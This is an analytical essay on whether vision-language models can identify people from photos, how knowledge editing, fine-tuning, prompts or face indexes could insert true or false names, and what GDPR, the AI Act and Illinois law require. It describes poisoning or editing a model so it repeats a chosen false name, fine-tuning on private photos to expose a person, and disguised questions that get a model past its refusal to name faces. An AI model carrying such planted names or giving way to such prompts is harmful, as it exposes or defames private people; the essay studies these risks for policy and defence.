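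A low score on one test is weak evidence that a model cannot recognize a face. The test included only people whom Kimi-K3, a large open-weight model, could name from a portrait, yet Kimi-K3 identified the wrong or missing person in about 6% of the altered pictures. So a model that can name someone in a clear portrait may not mention the same person in the corner of a crowded scene, particularly if the question is about something else.

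### People with little online presence

Nora's case depends on how models treat people who are not famous. The closest available test is *PII-VisBench* (Shahariar, Al Nazi and colleagues, 2026), which divided 200 faces into four equal groups by how much the web contains about them. The most visible group was mostly celebrities, and the next included regional celebrities and academics. The third was real people whose photos brought up little or nothing in Google's image search, and the fourth was AI-generated faces.

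The researchers asked 18 open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, for 20 details about each face, from name and age to home address and bank details. They measured how often a model refused and, when it didn't, how often its answers contained personal information. They also checked 100 questions from each group by hand, about half asking for a name and the rest for a date of birth.

| Who is in the photo | Refused | Gave personal details, when it did not refuse | Correct, out of 100 checked |
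|---|---|---|---|
| Highly visible people | 60.6% | 9.1% | 7 |
| Moderately visible people | 62.4% | 8.9% | 2 |
| People with almost no online presence | 69.0% | 5.3% | 0 |
| AI-generated faces | 66.4% | 6.5% | 0 |

Shahariar and colleagues interpret this as a privacy gap that affects famous people most, because the models have memorized information about them that safety training fails to suppress. The difference was larger for names alone. Models refused 47% of requests to name highly visible people, compared with 76% for people with almost no online presence.

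Part of that gap has a simpler explanation. The scoring treated phrases such as "I am unable" as refusals, so a model that correctly said it did not know a stranger could be counted as protecting her. Mistral Small 3.2 showed the reverse problem in July 2025. It had readily named Obama, but when shown a little-known blogger it said it could not identify people in images. Refusal rates for obscure people therefore mix refusals to name someone with failures to recognize them, and the two would have different consequences if someone removed the safety training.

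In the last column of the table, none of the 100 checked questions about people with little online presence produced a correct name or birth date. The models still gave some personal details about these people, but they did so at a similar rate for faces of people who don't exist, where every detail had to be invented. When LLaVA-1.5-7B didn't refuse to answer, it gave personal details in about 26% of its responses, whichever group the face came from. The larger model in the same family gave a street address for a person who doesn't exist.

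This is the best evidence against applying the recognition argument to Nora. If an ordinary open model cannot name her, an edit that inserts her name gives the model an ability it lacked. The check was small, though, and used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Nora also has more of an online presence than the people in the third group, whose photos led to almost no information about them. Her campaign pictures probably came with her name, so she may be closer to the group for which two answers in 100 were correct.

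Protection for people in any of these groups also changes between releases, so a short prompt may get a new version to discuss someone the previous version declined to discuss. Among models of similar size, the average refusal rate for highly visible people rose from 32% in Qwen2 to 61% in Qwen3, but fell from 90% in InternVL3 to 80% in InternVL3.5.

### Identifying someone the model has never seen

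A model can help somebody identify Nora without remembering her, by connecting pieces of evidence that the user supplies. *MultiPriv* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 40 invented people, each with ten images and a written profile. The material included faces, names, fingerprints, addresses, travel records and license plates. Since the people did not exist, any correct link had to come from the evidence rather than from anything a model had memorized about them.

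The benchmark tested more than 50 models on nine tasks. Some tasks only required a model to spot or read private information in an image. Others required it to decide whether two images concerned the same person, or to link a face to a place and then that place to an identity. In Nora's case, a stalker might have a campaign leaflet with her face and name, and a snapshot of her beside a parked car. Another picture, of that car outside a house, would link her to the house.

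Many models were good at the linking tasks. Qwen3-VL-32B scored 0.87 out of 1 and refused almost nothing. InternVL3.5-14B, which could barely name a celebrity, scored 0.83 in the 2025 version of *MultiPriv*. A model that can't recognize faces can still connect evidence.

The benchmark counted refusals as failures, which made cautious models look less able than they were. GPT-5 scored only 0.46 overall, but it refused 45% of the questions and scored 0.91 on those it answered. GPT-4o scored 0.56 overall and 0.92 on the questions it answered. A low overall score is therefore no sign of inability, although the models might not have done as well on the questions they refused, which may have been harder.

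GPT-5's refusal rate also varied with its reasoning setting and the language of the question. It refused 30% of the linking questions when set to reason briefly and 68% when set to reason at length. At the middle setting, it refused 56% of questions in Chinese and 43% in English. Sun and colleagues also found that asking a model to think step by step raised its score, from 0.52 to 0.55 for GPT-5 and from 0.86 to 0.91 for Qwen3-VL.

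Face databases are another way to identify people from photos, and probably the most effective one. Unlike a VLM, a database system turns each labelled photo into a vector, stores it with the person's name, and compares every new face with the stored vectors. Adding Nora takes one labelled photo and no training, and removing her means deleting an entry. The method works, though regulators have fined Clearview AI, a company that scraped faces from the web to build such a database.

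Dedicated face recognizers are also far more accurate than general models. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition*, showed open VLMs pairs of photos and asked whether both were of the same person. Half the pairs matched, so guessing would score 50%. The best VLM averaged 81.1% over six collections, and a standard face recognizer averaged 97.3%. When the two photos were taken 30 years apart, the scores were 66% and 98%. Some VLMs, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, did no better than guessing. The study left out commercial models for licensing reasons and did not report refusals separately.

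The same VLM also made more errors for some groups than others. On a dataset built to compare them, it was right about 77% of the time for white faces and 60% for African faces, while the face recognizer scored above 97% for every group.

The argument that editing adds little to the risk of exposure holds up well. Someone determined to find out who Nora is would do better with a face database and her old campaign photos than with an edited VLM. But the same comparison also weakens the claim that a VLM's own recognition is the main danger. If a database can already name her from one photo, a VLM that does it less reliably also adds little, except for people who have a chatbot but no access to such a database. Making the VLM forget her would then not help much, because the database would still include her.

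### Wrong names without any edit

Unedited models also put wrong names on faces, and some do it often. In the celebrity test from *VLMs Need Words*, InternVL3.5-14B gave 84 answers about 21 famous people. Nine were correct, 65 named somebody else, and ten stated that the model could not identify the person. The model identified one picture of Lionel Messi as Aaron Hernandez, an American football player convicted of murder. This is the same kind of harm as calling Nora by the name of a convicted fraudster, and it happened without any editing. However, the prompt required a name, and the pictures were AI-generated versions of a real photo, which may have made recognition harder.

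Other mistakes seem to come from who else is in the photo. In July 2025, Mistral Small 3.2 was given a photo of Mark Zuckerberg walking with his wife, Priscilla Chan, and identified her as Sheryl Sandberg, a former senior executive at his company. The two women do not look alike, but Sandberg appears beside Zuckerberg in many published photos. A model could misidentify a bystander photographed with someone famous in the same way.

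A familiar scene can have the same effect. Bao and colleagues took 132 famous pictures and replaced the public figure in each with a synthetic face. When asked only who was in the picture, six of the 36 models named the original figure at least half the time, and one did so in 72.7% of its answers. Failure to tell the faces apart explains only part of this. For 55 of the pictures, Kimi-K3 could distinguish the replacement face from the original when shown each face alone. Yet when asked whether the full versions of those pictures were real, it still named the original figure in 31% of its answers.

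A model can also make false accusations without a picture. Hintersdorf and colleagues recall that BlenderBot, a chatbot made by Meta, called the former Dutch politician Marietje Schaake a terrorist. The error involved only text, and no one had edited the model to produce it.

These cases support the view that models already misname people and that a ban on malicious editing would not fix this. They also show that unedited models tend to give varying wrong names, while an attack can make a model repeat the same one. InternVL3.5-14B gave the BTS singer J-Hope four different wrong names in four pictures, so a user who asked twice might notice the problem. The poisoned model that called Donald Trump Joe Biden did so almost every time. Five customers who asked an unedited model to identify Nora from a photo might get five different names and have no reason to believe any of them, but after a successful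 edit, all five could get the name Petra Lomond.

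## The view that editing is needed to correct and protect people

If unedited models put wrong names on faces, someone has to be able to fix the mistakes. On this third view, a company whose model calls Nora Velling a convicted fraudster owes her a correction, and editing is the only practical way to make one. European law normally gives a company a month to act on such a request. Retraining a large model for each complaint would cost far too much and could easily take longer than a month, while an edit can take seconds.

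Retraining might not remove the error. A developer could delete a false document from the training data and retrain the model, but models also generate false claims that appear in no document. An edit targets the model's answer directly, so a developer can use one without tracing the error to its source.

### Two complaints against OpenAI

The privacy group noyb has brought two complaints about false statements by ChatGPT. Both concern text, but they show what happens when someone asks for a correction.

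The first complaint, which noyb filed with the Austrian data-protection authority in April 2024, was about a wrong date of birth. noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) describes how ChatGPT repeatedly gave the wrong date for a public figure. Schrems told Fortune (2024) that he was that person. He asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date, and the company replied that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts that included his name, but only by blocking everything about him. The complaint also said that OpenAI had not told Schrems what data it held on him or where the data came from.

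Methods for editing single facts had been public since 2022, so OpenAI's reply does not show that a correction was technically impossible. The company may not have trusted such methods in a product with millions of users, which would have been reasonable given that ROME changed many unrelated answers in later tests.

The second complaint, which noyb (2025) filed in Norway for Arve Hjalmar Holmen, was far more serious. Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, had asked ChatGPT who he was. According to the complaint, the answer was that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year sentence. He has no criminal record, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. He told the BBC, in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that he worried someone might read the story and believe it.

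OpenAI answered Holmen with a standard reply. After the complaint became public, the company said it was still reviewing his case and working on accuracy in general, The Decoder reported. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to fine OpenAI and to order what amounts to a knowledge edit, in which the company would delete the false output and "fine-tune" its model to give accurate results about Holmen.

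By the time noyb filed the complaint, ChatGPT had stopped producing the story. According to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, noyb attributes this to the chatbot's new ability to search the web. If noyb is right, search works like the editing methods that add something around the model, and the model could still produce the story with search turned off.

It is also unclear how often the model made the claim. The Decoder could not reproduce it with ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and without the full chat history it could not rule out that Holmen's earlier prompts had influenced the answer. noyb said ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats was off and that the answer had appeared in other accounts, but it published no evidence for the second claim. A falsehood that appears only once is hard to correct because the developer has no stable wrong answer to replace.

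The Austrian authority passed Schrems's complaint to its Irish counterpart, which was still handling it in March 2025. Neither complaint appears to have led to a public decision since then, so no regulator has settled whether a company must change a model to correct the model's output about one person.

### What data-protection law requires

Both complaints rely on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 5(1)(d) requires the controller, whoever decides why and how to use personal data, to keep the data accurate. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives each person the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected.

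Article 17 gives people a right to erasure on certain grounds, such as when a company has used their data unlawfully, or when they object to its use and the company has no overriding reason to continue. The right has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information. Nora would have a stronger claim to erasure as a pharmacist hiding from a stalker than as a candidate in the next council election. A rival could not make the request for her, because the right belongs to the person the data describes.

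Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits using biometric data to identify someone uniquely, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A photograph becomes biometric data only when someone processes it by technical means that allow unique identification. A face database clearly processes photographs this way. A VLM converts the whole picture into vectors for many purposes, and it is less certain whether that counts when the model happens to name the person.

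None of these rules had changed by early December 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package, but the proposal would not change the articles on accuracy, rectification and erasure. Member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reported that the European Parliament was due to settle its position in February, after which Parliament and the Council can negotiate a final text.

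The Digital Omnibus's changes to Article 9 could affect editing more. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), developers who found sensitive data in an AI system would have to remove it or, if removal took disproportionate effort, keep it out of the system's answers. A February draft, the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), gave the example of memorized data that a developer could remove only by re-engineering the model. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected to letting sensitive data stay in AI systems on these grounds. According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the position member states agreed on in October would still allow sensitive data in AI training, with new safeguards.

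The reach of this exception would depend on how well editing works. A developer that could easily edit out information about Nora would struggle to argue that removing it took disproportionate effort. If no edit could reliably remove it, the developer could keep the information in the model and block answers that reveal it, even if she had asked for erasure. The February draft also denied the exception to anyone who needed the sensitive data for their purpose, so a company that built a VLM to recognize faces could not have used the exception.

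Another proposed article concerns companies' legal grounds for using personal data in AI. noyb's *AI* (2026) criticizes it for presuming that a company's interest in AI outweighs people's right to privacy. People would keep their existing right to object, but ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* calls that right largely theoretical after training, because there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution from a finished model. This is probably the best legal argument for developing removal edits, since without them a person could win an objection and see no change in the model.

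### Whether a model holds personal data

The right to rectification applies to personal data, so it matters whether a model's weights contain any. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, considered this in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that only some models trained on personal data are anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case.

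The test for whether a model is anonymous has two parts. The chance of extracting personal data about people in the training set, by means that someone is reasonably likely to use, must be insignificant. The chance of getting such data by querying the model, whether on purpose or by accident, must also be insignificant. If a model fails either part, it is not anonymous and the GDPR applies to it. Inaccurate data can still count as personal data, because a model may infer false details about a real person from statistical patterns.

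The Board holds that a model designed to answer questions about specific people using personal data from its training cannot be anonymous. For other models, it reasons that training data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters, in a mathematical form that looks nothing like the original but still lets someone recover it.

Hamburg's data-protection authority had taken the opposite position in a July 2024 discussion paper, arguing that a large language model stores no personal data because training breaks text into fragments of words and keeps only numerical relationships between them. It said a name in an answer does not prove that the model had stored it, since the model generates each new answer from probabilities. Hamburg accepted that researchers had extracted training data from some models, but considered such extraction too difficult in practice to change its conclusion.

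On Hamburg's view, people still have rights over the inputs and outputs of a service such as ChatGPT. They can demand that its operator correct or block an answer, but not that it change the model itself. For example, Holmen could ask OpenAI for a filter but could not require it to fine-tune the model.

The disagreement matters most for open-weight models. If Hamburg is right, a company that publishes a model file without running a service on it has no obligation to Nora over what the file contains. She would have to approach each operator separately, and some would be individuals running the model at home. If the Board is right, the file itself may contain her personal data, and the company could be responsible for it.

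Experiments with faces support the Board's view, at least for famous people. Webster and Furon often got a public figure's name out of GPT-4o with one photo and a disguised question. This takes no unusual skill or equipment, so it is hard to call the chance of obtaining a name insignificant. Hamburg's argument about fragments of words also fits this case poorly, because the photo contains no name and the model has to link the face to one.

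The evidence helps Nora less. If the developer never trained the model on her pictures, the model may contain no information about her and still call her Petra Lomond because the two women look alike. The Board's test concerns people in the training data, so in that case Nora could complain about the false answer but would have little basis for saying that the weights contain her data. Both positions would then lead to much the same result, a claim against whoever runs the service.

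### Face-recognition laws and naming from memory

Lawmakers wrote the main rules on face recognition with databases in mind. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that build or expand face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras. It also bans police from identifying people by their faces in public in real time, with exceptions for cases such as searching for a missing person. The Act classifies other systems that identify people at a distance as high-risk. In most cases, at least two people must confirm a match from such a system before anyone acts on it.

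The Act defines biometric identification as comparing a person's biometric data with data stored in a database. A VLM that names Nora from memory doesn't look anything up, and the Board wrote in its opinion that models usually contain no separate records that someone could isolate. Such a VLM therefore probably falls outside the Act's rules on identification, though a court could decide that a model's weights serve the same function as a database. The EU adopted amendments in June 2026 but kept the Act's main provisions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) and EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

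The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private companies to tell people in writing and get a written release before collecting scans of their face geometry. People can sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation and $5,000 over an intentional or reckless one. The law exempts photographs, but courts have allowed claims over face scans made from photographs.

Whether this law covers a VLM depends on what counts as a "scan". In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled that numerical descriptions of faces fell outside the law if they could not identify anyone. The vectors inside a VLM describe the whole picture, including the shelves behind Nora, and for most people they don't lead to a name. If the model names Nora from them, she could argue that they identify her. Either way, the law would not give her a right to a correction, because it regulates the collection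 and handling of biometric data and has no rule about accuracy.

These definitions would give a developer who wanted to avoid biometric law a reason to choose a less reversible editing method. Li and Shi's table of face keys makes an insertion easy to inspect and undo, but it is plainly a database of faces. It therefore falls under these laws more clearly than a change to the weights that does the same thing and is much harder to undo.

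### What blind users would gain

The blind users who tested Be My AI wanted to know who was in front of them, but OpenAI's rule against naming anyone kept them from learning what sighted people can see at a glance. Their need supports inserting new knowledge about people as well as correcting existing knowledge, because blind users most want to recognize relatives, friends and colleagues, whom models seldom learn about in training.

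The comparison with sighted people also limits how much naming the argument supports. Nora's neighbors recognize her because they have met her or seen her campaign posters, and a sighted stranger on a train would not know her name. Equal access would let her father's app recognize people he knows and people in public life, but would not require it to identify every passer-by.

An app can do this without changing a model for everyone. Microsoft's Seeing AI, which describes the world to blind users, lets them photograph someone they know and save the name so the app can recognize that person later. Nora could agree to be in her father's list and ask him to delete the entry if she changed her mind. A table like Li and Shi's would suit this purpose, and no stranger using the same model would learn her name from it.

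The law allows such an app in some circumstances. The GDPR doesn't apply to what Nora's father does for purely personal purposes, but it does apply to the company behind the app if that company handles the face data. Nora's explicit consent would then satisfy Article 9. The Council of the EU's February draft mentioned better accessibility as a benefit that can count in favor of using personal data. The draft's new exception for biometrics would not apply, because it covers only checks in which people prove who they claim to be, and the app has to work out which of several people is standing there.

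Consent is harder to arrange at a party or a meeting, where a blind user may want to know who has just joined the conversation. To find the few people on the list, the app has to scan every face, including those of guests who never agreed to it, if only for a moment. Processing the faces on the phone without keeping the results would reduce the harm, but the app would still have to scan strangers.

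### Whether to correct, suppress or remove

Nora's interests can conflict even if every kind of edit works perfectly. Correcting "Petra Lomond" to "Nora Velling" ends the false association with a fraud conviction, but only by linking her face to her real name, which a stalker could then get from a photo of her.

She does not legally have to make this choice, because Article 5(1)(d) lets a company either erase inaccurate data or rectify it. The company could remove the wrong name without replacing it with another. In the notation of an edit, y is "Petra Lomond" and y′ is an answer such as "a woman in a white coat". Petra could ask for the same change, since the model's answer is also false about her. The company would not need to learn who is really in the photo.

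Suppressing all names doesn't require her name or face, so it protects even people who have never heard of the model, though to her father's detriment. A rule for one person has to identify that person. A filter that blocks the words "Nora Velling" also blocks answers about anyone else with that name, and it doesn't block "Petra Lomond". A filter that recognizes her face needs a stored description of it, the kind of record she may have wanted to avoid.

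Schrems faced a version of this problem in text. He wanted one date corrected, and OpenAI offered only to hide everything about him. For a public figure, hiding everything can be worse than the error, because people who look him up learn nothing about his work. Holmen might well have accepted the offer, since he did not want strangers to read about him at all.

To remove information about her from the model, a company needs enough data to find it, usually some photos and a name, but it can delete that data afterwards.

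| Remedy | What a user gets from her photo | What the company needs from her | What the model still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the name | "Nora Velling" | Photos and her name | A link from her face to her name |
| Erase the wrong name only | A description with no name | Photos | Anything it knew about her by name |
| Suppress all naming | A refusal | Nothing | Everything it knew before |
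| Suppress naming for her alone | A refusal | Her name or a stored description of her face | Everything it knew before |
| Remove her | A description with no name | Photos and her name, for the removal | Nothing about her |

The table assumes that each remedy works as intended. If one doesn't, the harm to her depends on how it fails. If a correction works only for the photo she sent, the model may still give Petra's name for other pictures of her. If a refusal fails, the model may give her true name or the false one, whichever it had learned.

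For most private people, erasing the wrong name seems the best default. It ends the false accusation without making them easier to find. Correcting the name makes more sense for someone who wants to be recognized, such as a candidate whose posters a model attributes to her opponent. Nora may want to be recognized during a campaign but not afterward. If she has consented to having her face linked to her name, the GDPR lets her withdraw that consent at any time, so a company that offers to add her true name also needs a way to remove it.

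## What changing the model adds to an attacker's existing means

The three views disagree first about marginal risk, the harm that editing makes possible beyond what people can already do. Anyone with Nora Velling's name and a photo of her can use a computer to link the two without altering a model, so the danger of an altered model depends on what it offers an attacker that other methods don't.

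*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes six steps for assessing claims of added risk. An analyst should identify the threat, describe the existing risk, describe the existing defenses, present evidence of added risk, consider how easily defenses could adapt, and state the assumptions. Of the seven earlier misuse studies the paper checked against these steps, six were incomplete. The argument that editing is dangerous is also incomplete, because Youssef and colleagues do not measure the added risk.

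### Four routes to a name

An attacker can put a labelled photo in a VLM's prompt, store it in a face index outside the model, fine-tune a model on many photos, or make a single knowledge edit, which here means one that changes the weights. Researchers also call IKE an editing method, but it works through the prompt, so its results count here as evidence about prompting.

| Route | What the attacker must already have | Who can then learn the name | How long it lasts | How to undo it |
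|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo and name in the prompt | One labelled photo and a VLM that will compare faces | People in that conversation, or all users if the operator adds the prompt | Until the conversation ends or the operator drops the prompt | Delete the prompt |
| External face index | One labelled photo and a face-recognition network | Anyone with access to the index | Until someone deletes the entry | Delete the entry from every copy |
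| Fine-tuning | Several labelled photos, the model's weights and computing time | Anyone who can query the altered model | As long as copies exist, though later training may weaken it | Go back to the original weights |
| Single knowledge edit | One labelled photo, the model's weights and editing software | Anyone who can query the altered model | As long as copies exist, though later training may weaken it | Go back to the original weights |

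Who can learn the name depends more on who runs the system than on the route. The operator of a public chatbot could add Nora's photo and name to every conversation without showing users, or have the chatbot search a face index before it answers. *Ego* (2026) describes an efficient way to supply such references, intended for personal assistants. Its method reduces one or more photos of a subject to a small set of vectors and gives them to the VLM as context for later questions. A stranger who asked this chatbot about Nora could get the same answer an edited model would give, and couldn't tell the difference.

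The routes differ more once people download the model and run it themselves. Anyone who downloads altered weights also gets the name stored in them, while a prompt or an index stays with the operator unless someone copies it too. The added risk therefore comes mostly from open-weight models that people share.

### How much one photo achieves

For an attacker with one photo, prompting is the easiest route and often works well. In *IIR-VLM*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) showed models a photo of a face and five similar-looking candidates, one of which was the same person. Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the right candidate 84.8% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 72.8%, compared with 20% for guessing. A smaller Qwen model that they had trained to match pictures in general reached 91.4% without training on the people in the test.

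Shi and colleagues also compared their one-photo method with methods that train a model separately on each subject, using several photos. On one benchmark, the one-photo method scored 92.8% and the best of the others 92.4%. On another, it scored 88.8% and the best of the others 96.4%. Training on a particular subject can therefore help, but not always. Both benchmarks included pets and belongings as well as people.

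Picking Nora out of a line-up is easier than recognizing her in the street, because one of the five candidates is always right. *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) measured how well VLMs decide whether two faces belong to the same person. On one collection of photos, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was wrong about 35% of the time when its threshold was set so that it missed true matches at the same rate as it accepted false ones. If strangers were as hard to tell apart from Nora as the people in that collection were from each other, the model would mistake about 35 in every 100 strangers for her. All the models did better on a collection with more photos of each person.

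A face index does that job better. It also needs only one labelled photo, and the face recognizer that Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel tested was far more accurate than any open VLM.

The MIKE benchmark comes closest to comparing prompting and altering a model on equal terms. Li and colleagues gave each method one photo of a subject that the model could not name. The table shows the scores for MiniGPT-4. The last column measures whether the model still gave its original answer to a question about a different subject.

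| Method | What changes | Names the subject in a new photo | Uses the name in a caption | Leaves another subject's answer unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | Weights | 69.4 | 17.4 | 32.5 |
| SERAC | External memory | 72.3 | 74.6 | 11.6 |
| IKE | Prompt | 93.1 | 9.0 | 86.3 |

For the question "Who is this?", the prompt worked better than the weight edit on a new photo and disturbed other answers much less. It was worse at getting the name into a caption, although MEND was also poor at this. MEND and SERAC scored higher with more photos, but most of the gain came from the second photo and little came after the fourth. Extra photos also tended to disturb more answers about other subjects. An attacker who used more pictures of Nora might therefore get a model that recognized her more reliably but also misnamed more of her neighbors.

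Experiments that swap one famous name for another make weight edits look more effective than this. On the same model, Wu and colleagues found that MEND's new name carried over to other photos 99.3% of the time, compared with a score of 69.4 on MIKE. The two benchmarks use different pictures and scoring, which may explain some of the gap. Still, IKE's figure differed by only about 7 points between them, which suggests that weight edits have particular trouble with unfamiliar names, and Nora's would be unfamiliar to most models.

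Prompting also worked better than editing weights for personal information. Du and colleagues taught MiniGPT-4 invented details about users' pets, belongings and favorite singers, then asked about them with a picture. IKE, which puts the new facts in the prompt, scored 55%, compared with 41% for MEND and 39% for fine-tuning the language layers. Few of the facts they tested were of a kind that would endanger someone, but the results give no reason to think a weight edit is the best way to attach such facts to a face.

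### What fine-tuning on private photos can teach

Fine-tuning on more photos can teach a model more about a person than their name. Suppose a former friend of Nora's has photos from a shared album that show her car, her partner and a family dinner. The friend could train a VLM on them and put the model online. A stranger who uploaded a snapshot of Nora might learn who she is, what she owns and whom she lives with.

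In March 2026, researchers tested this threat on three open VLMs: LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2. Their dataset covered seven scenarios, one about a person's identity alone and the other six about the person's property, classmates, colleagues, partner, family and friends. Each scenario had ten people, with about 25 images of each.

After fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5 identified the person in 94% of tests with brief prompts and 95% with more complex ones. The researchers reported that such models could also learn relationships and possessions. Single edits have achieved much less. Wu and colleagues found that edited models usually could not use facts about the new name when asked about a picture.

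The attacker's training set for each person mixed real private photos with synthetic variations of them, and the researchers found that models could learn these links even from synthetic datasets. Having only a few pictures online may therefore protect someone like Nora less than it seems. However, the 94% and 95% figures come from the mixed sets, so they don't show how well an attacker would do with six real photos alone.

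Correct answers about relationships are harder to interpret than correct names. In one version of the experiment, with photos altered to resist training, Qwen-VL identified the person in about 2% of tests on couples but gave the right relationship in 13%. It may have guessed some of those relationships from the scene, such as two people holding hands. The researchers also found that when photos were heavily blurred, a fine-tuned model tended to return information from its training whatever the picture showed, so a user could get Nora's details in reply to a photo of somebody else.

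This experiment is strong evidence that an attacker can build a model that exposes particular people. It is not evidence about single-fact edits, because the fine-tuning used many images and descriptions of each person, whereas an edit usually starts from one example. Another limitation is that all three models date from 2023. For private facts in a model, ordinary fine-tuning is a greater concern than knowledge editing, and a ban on knowledge-editing software would not cover it.

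### Whether inserting a name reveals anything

The main argument for a small marginal risk is that an attacker can use insertion only to spread what he already knows. The customer with a grudge has to know Nora's name before he can insert it, so he learns nothing about who she is from the edit. The attack that Webster and Furon tested can reveal a stranger's name to the attacker, but inserting one name cannot.

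Editing is also little use to an attacker trying to identify someone from scattered evidence, because he does not yet know what to insert. He can use an unmodified model instead, even a small one. In the linking tests by Sun and colleagues, Qwen3-VL-8B did about as well as the 32B version.

But the argument covers only what the attacker learns, and the harm to Nora depends on what everyone else learns. If a man who doesn't know her photographs her on a train and happens to use the altered model, he can get her name from the photo, and perhaps the pharmacy where she works. He might never find an ordinary web post with her photo and name, because he has no name to search for. A face index would also identify her, probably more accurately, so the added risk is large compared with a web post but small compared with an index he can use.

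The argument also weakens when someone inserts many people at once. Suppose an attacker has a leaked staff directory with 5,000 faces and names, but doesn't know which name belongs to a woman he saw on a bus. Once a system has learned the directory, he can show it her picture to get her name. An index is again the better tool, because adding thousands of entries takes almost no time, while a long series of weight edits can damage a model.

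A system that recognizes Nora could also search thousands of festival photos for her and reveal that she was there on Saturday, and with whom, which an attacker could not learn from her name alone. Weight edits seem bad at this so far. When Li and colleagues asked edited models whether the subject appeared in a crowded picture, MEND scored about 50, roughly what guessing would give on a yes-or-no question. SERAC scored 100, but it also changed most answers about other subjects, so its score is weak evidence that it recognized anyone.

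Altered weights do hide where a name came from better than an index or a web post does. A post has an address and usually an account behind it, and Nora can find it by searching for her name and ask the site to remove it. A name in a model's weights does not appear in any search, and a user who sees it will probably assume that the model learned it from public sources in training. Nora may hear about it only when a stranger greets her by name. An index hidden behind a chatbot would be just as invisible from outside, but whoever ran the service could find her entry by reading through the index. A developer who downloads an altered model cannot read through its weights in the same way.

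Spreading private facts about Nora matters more than spreading her name alone. Many people in her town know her name, but far fewer know her partner's name, her car and where she spends her evenings. An attacker who links all of these facts to her face in a model already knows them, but he gives strangers a profile that only a few friends could have assembled. He could also put the profile in a prompt or an index, so fine-tuning adds a way to distribute it without showing it openly.

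Image generators are the closest precedent for models built to target particular people. People have fine-tuned open models to make sexualized images of specific individuals without their consent. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* found clear evidence that these models add harm, even though Photoshop had long made such images possible, because a shared model lets people with no expertise make them. The same could happen with recognition if an attacker shared a model that named everyone in Nora's town. But an image model gives its user new pictures with every request, whereas the edited VLM gives one name, which could be sent in a text message. I expect much less demand for it, except from people who want to identify many strangers, and an index would serve them better.

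### What an edited model adds to a false caption

For false names, it matters less who already knows the truth, because nobody learns anything true, so the fair comparison is with other ways of lying about someone. An attacker can post a photo of Nora in the town's online group with the caption "Petra Lomond, convicted of fraud". This takes a minute, requires no model, and reaches people who know her. A doctored image could even show her in handcuffs. An edited VLM is a much worse way to start a rumor, because so few people would show it her picture.

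The advantage of changing the model is that it can make a rumor seem true. Suppose a neighbor doubts the caption, takes his own photo of Nora and asks a VLM who she is. If the model has been altered and answers "Petra Lomond", he has what looks like independent confirmation. The attacker didn't need to see or alter that photo, because a successful model edit can also affect answers about photos taken later, while a caption applies to only one picture.

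This only works if the neighbor happens to use the altered model. If he asks a second chatbot, it will probably refuse or give a different name, and a model that searches the web may find Nora's old campaign page. Guards who rely on a shop's camera software may have no second system to check, but an attacker who could alter the software's model could probably also alter the shop's list of known faces, which would be simpler.

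Poor precision also limits the attack. In Li and colleagues' tests, MEND scored only about a third on leaving answers about other subjects unchanged. The changed answers did not necessarily give the inserted name, but an edit that made the model call several customers Petra Lomond would harm more people and reveal the tampering. A caption avoids these side effects because it names only the person the attacker chose.

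A lie is harder to correct in a model than in a caption. Nora's friends can reply to a false caption and the group's moderator can delete it, but a model file has no place for replies, and nobody can be sure of deleting every copy. Altered weights therefore add the most to an attacker's existing methods when the lie is a false name, though mainly by making it more believable and longer-lasting after someone has spread it by other means.

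### An experiment that could settle the dispute

Existing studies have tested the routes on different people, photos and models. A better experiment would recruit volunteers who, like Nora, have only a few pictures online, and use the same photos of each volunteer for all four routes. The researchers would use one current open-weight model, give each route equal time and computing power, and keep the altered copies private. They would repeat the test with one, three and ten photos, because a route that needs ten may be useless against most private people.

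The researchers should mainly measure how often each system correctly names the volunteers in pictures taken on other days and in other places. How often it gives a volunteer's name to look-alikes and strangers is just as important, because a system that gave everyone the same name would score perfectly on photos of the person with that name. The researchers should test true names, false names and attached facts separately. They should also compress and retrain the altered models, as people who republish models often do, and check which names the models still give.

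To measure spread, researchers could give snapshots of the volunteers to participants who don't know them. Some participants would use one of the four systems and others only a search engine. The difference between these groups would be the added risk of exposure, at least from people with access to the altered system. To test false names, researchers could show participants a false caption, have them consult either an altered model or an ordinary one, and measure how much the altered model's answer increased their belief in the caption.

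If prompts and indexes were as accurate as weight changes and participants learned as much from them, the only remaining reasons to consider editing especially dangerous would be that edits can be concealed and copied. If a single edit from one photo reliably named volunteers without misidentifying strangers, and survived retraining, the argument that editing adds little would be much weaker, because anyone could hide a working recognizer for one person inside an ordinary model download. Based on the results so far, I think the first outcome is more likely for single edits. Fine-tuning is less certain, because it has already taught models private facts with high success, and nobody has compared it with a prompt containing the same photos and facts.

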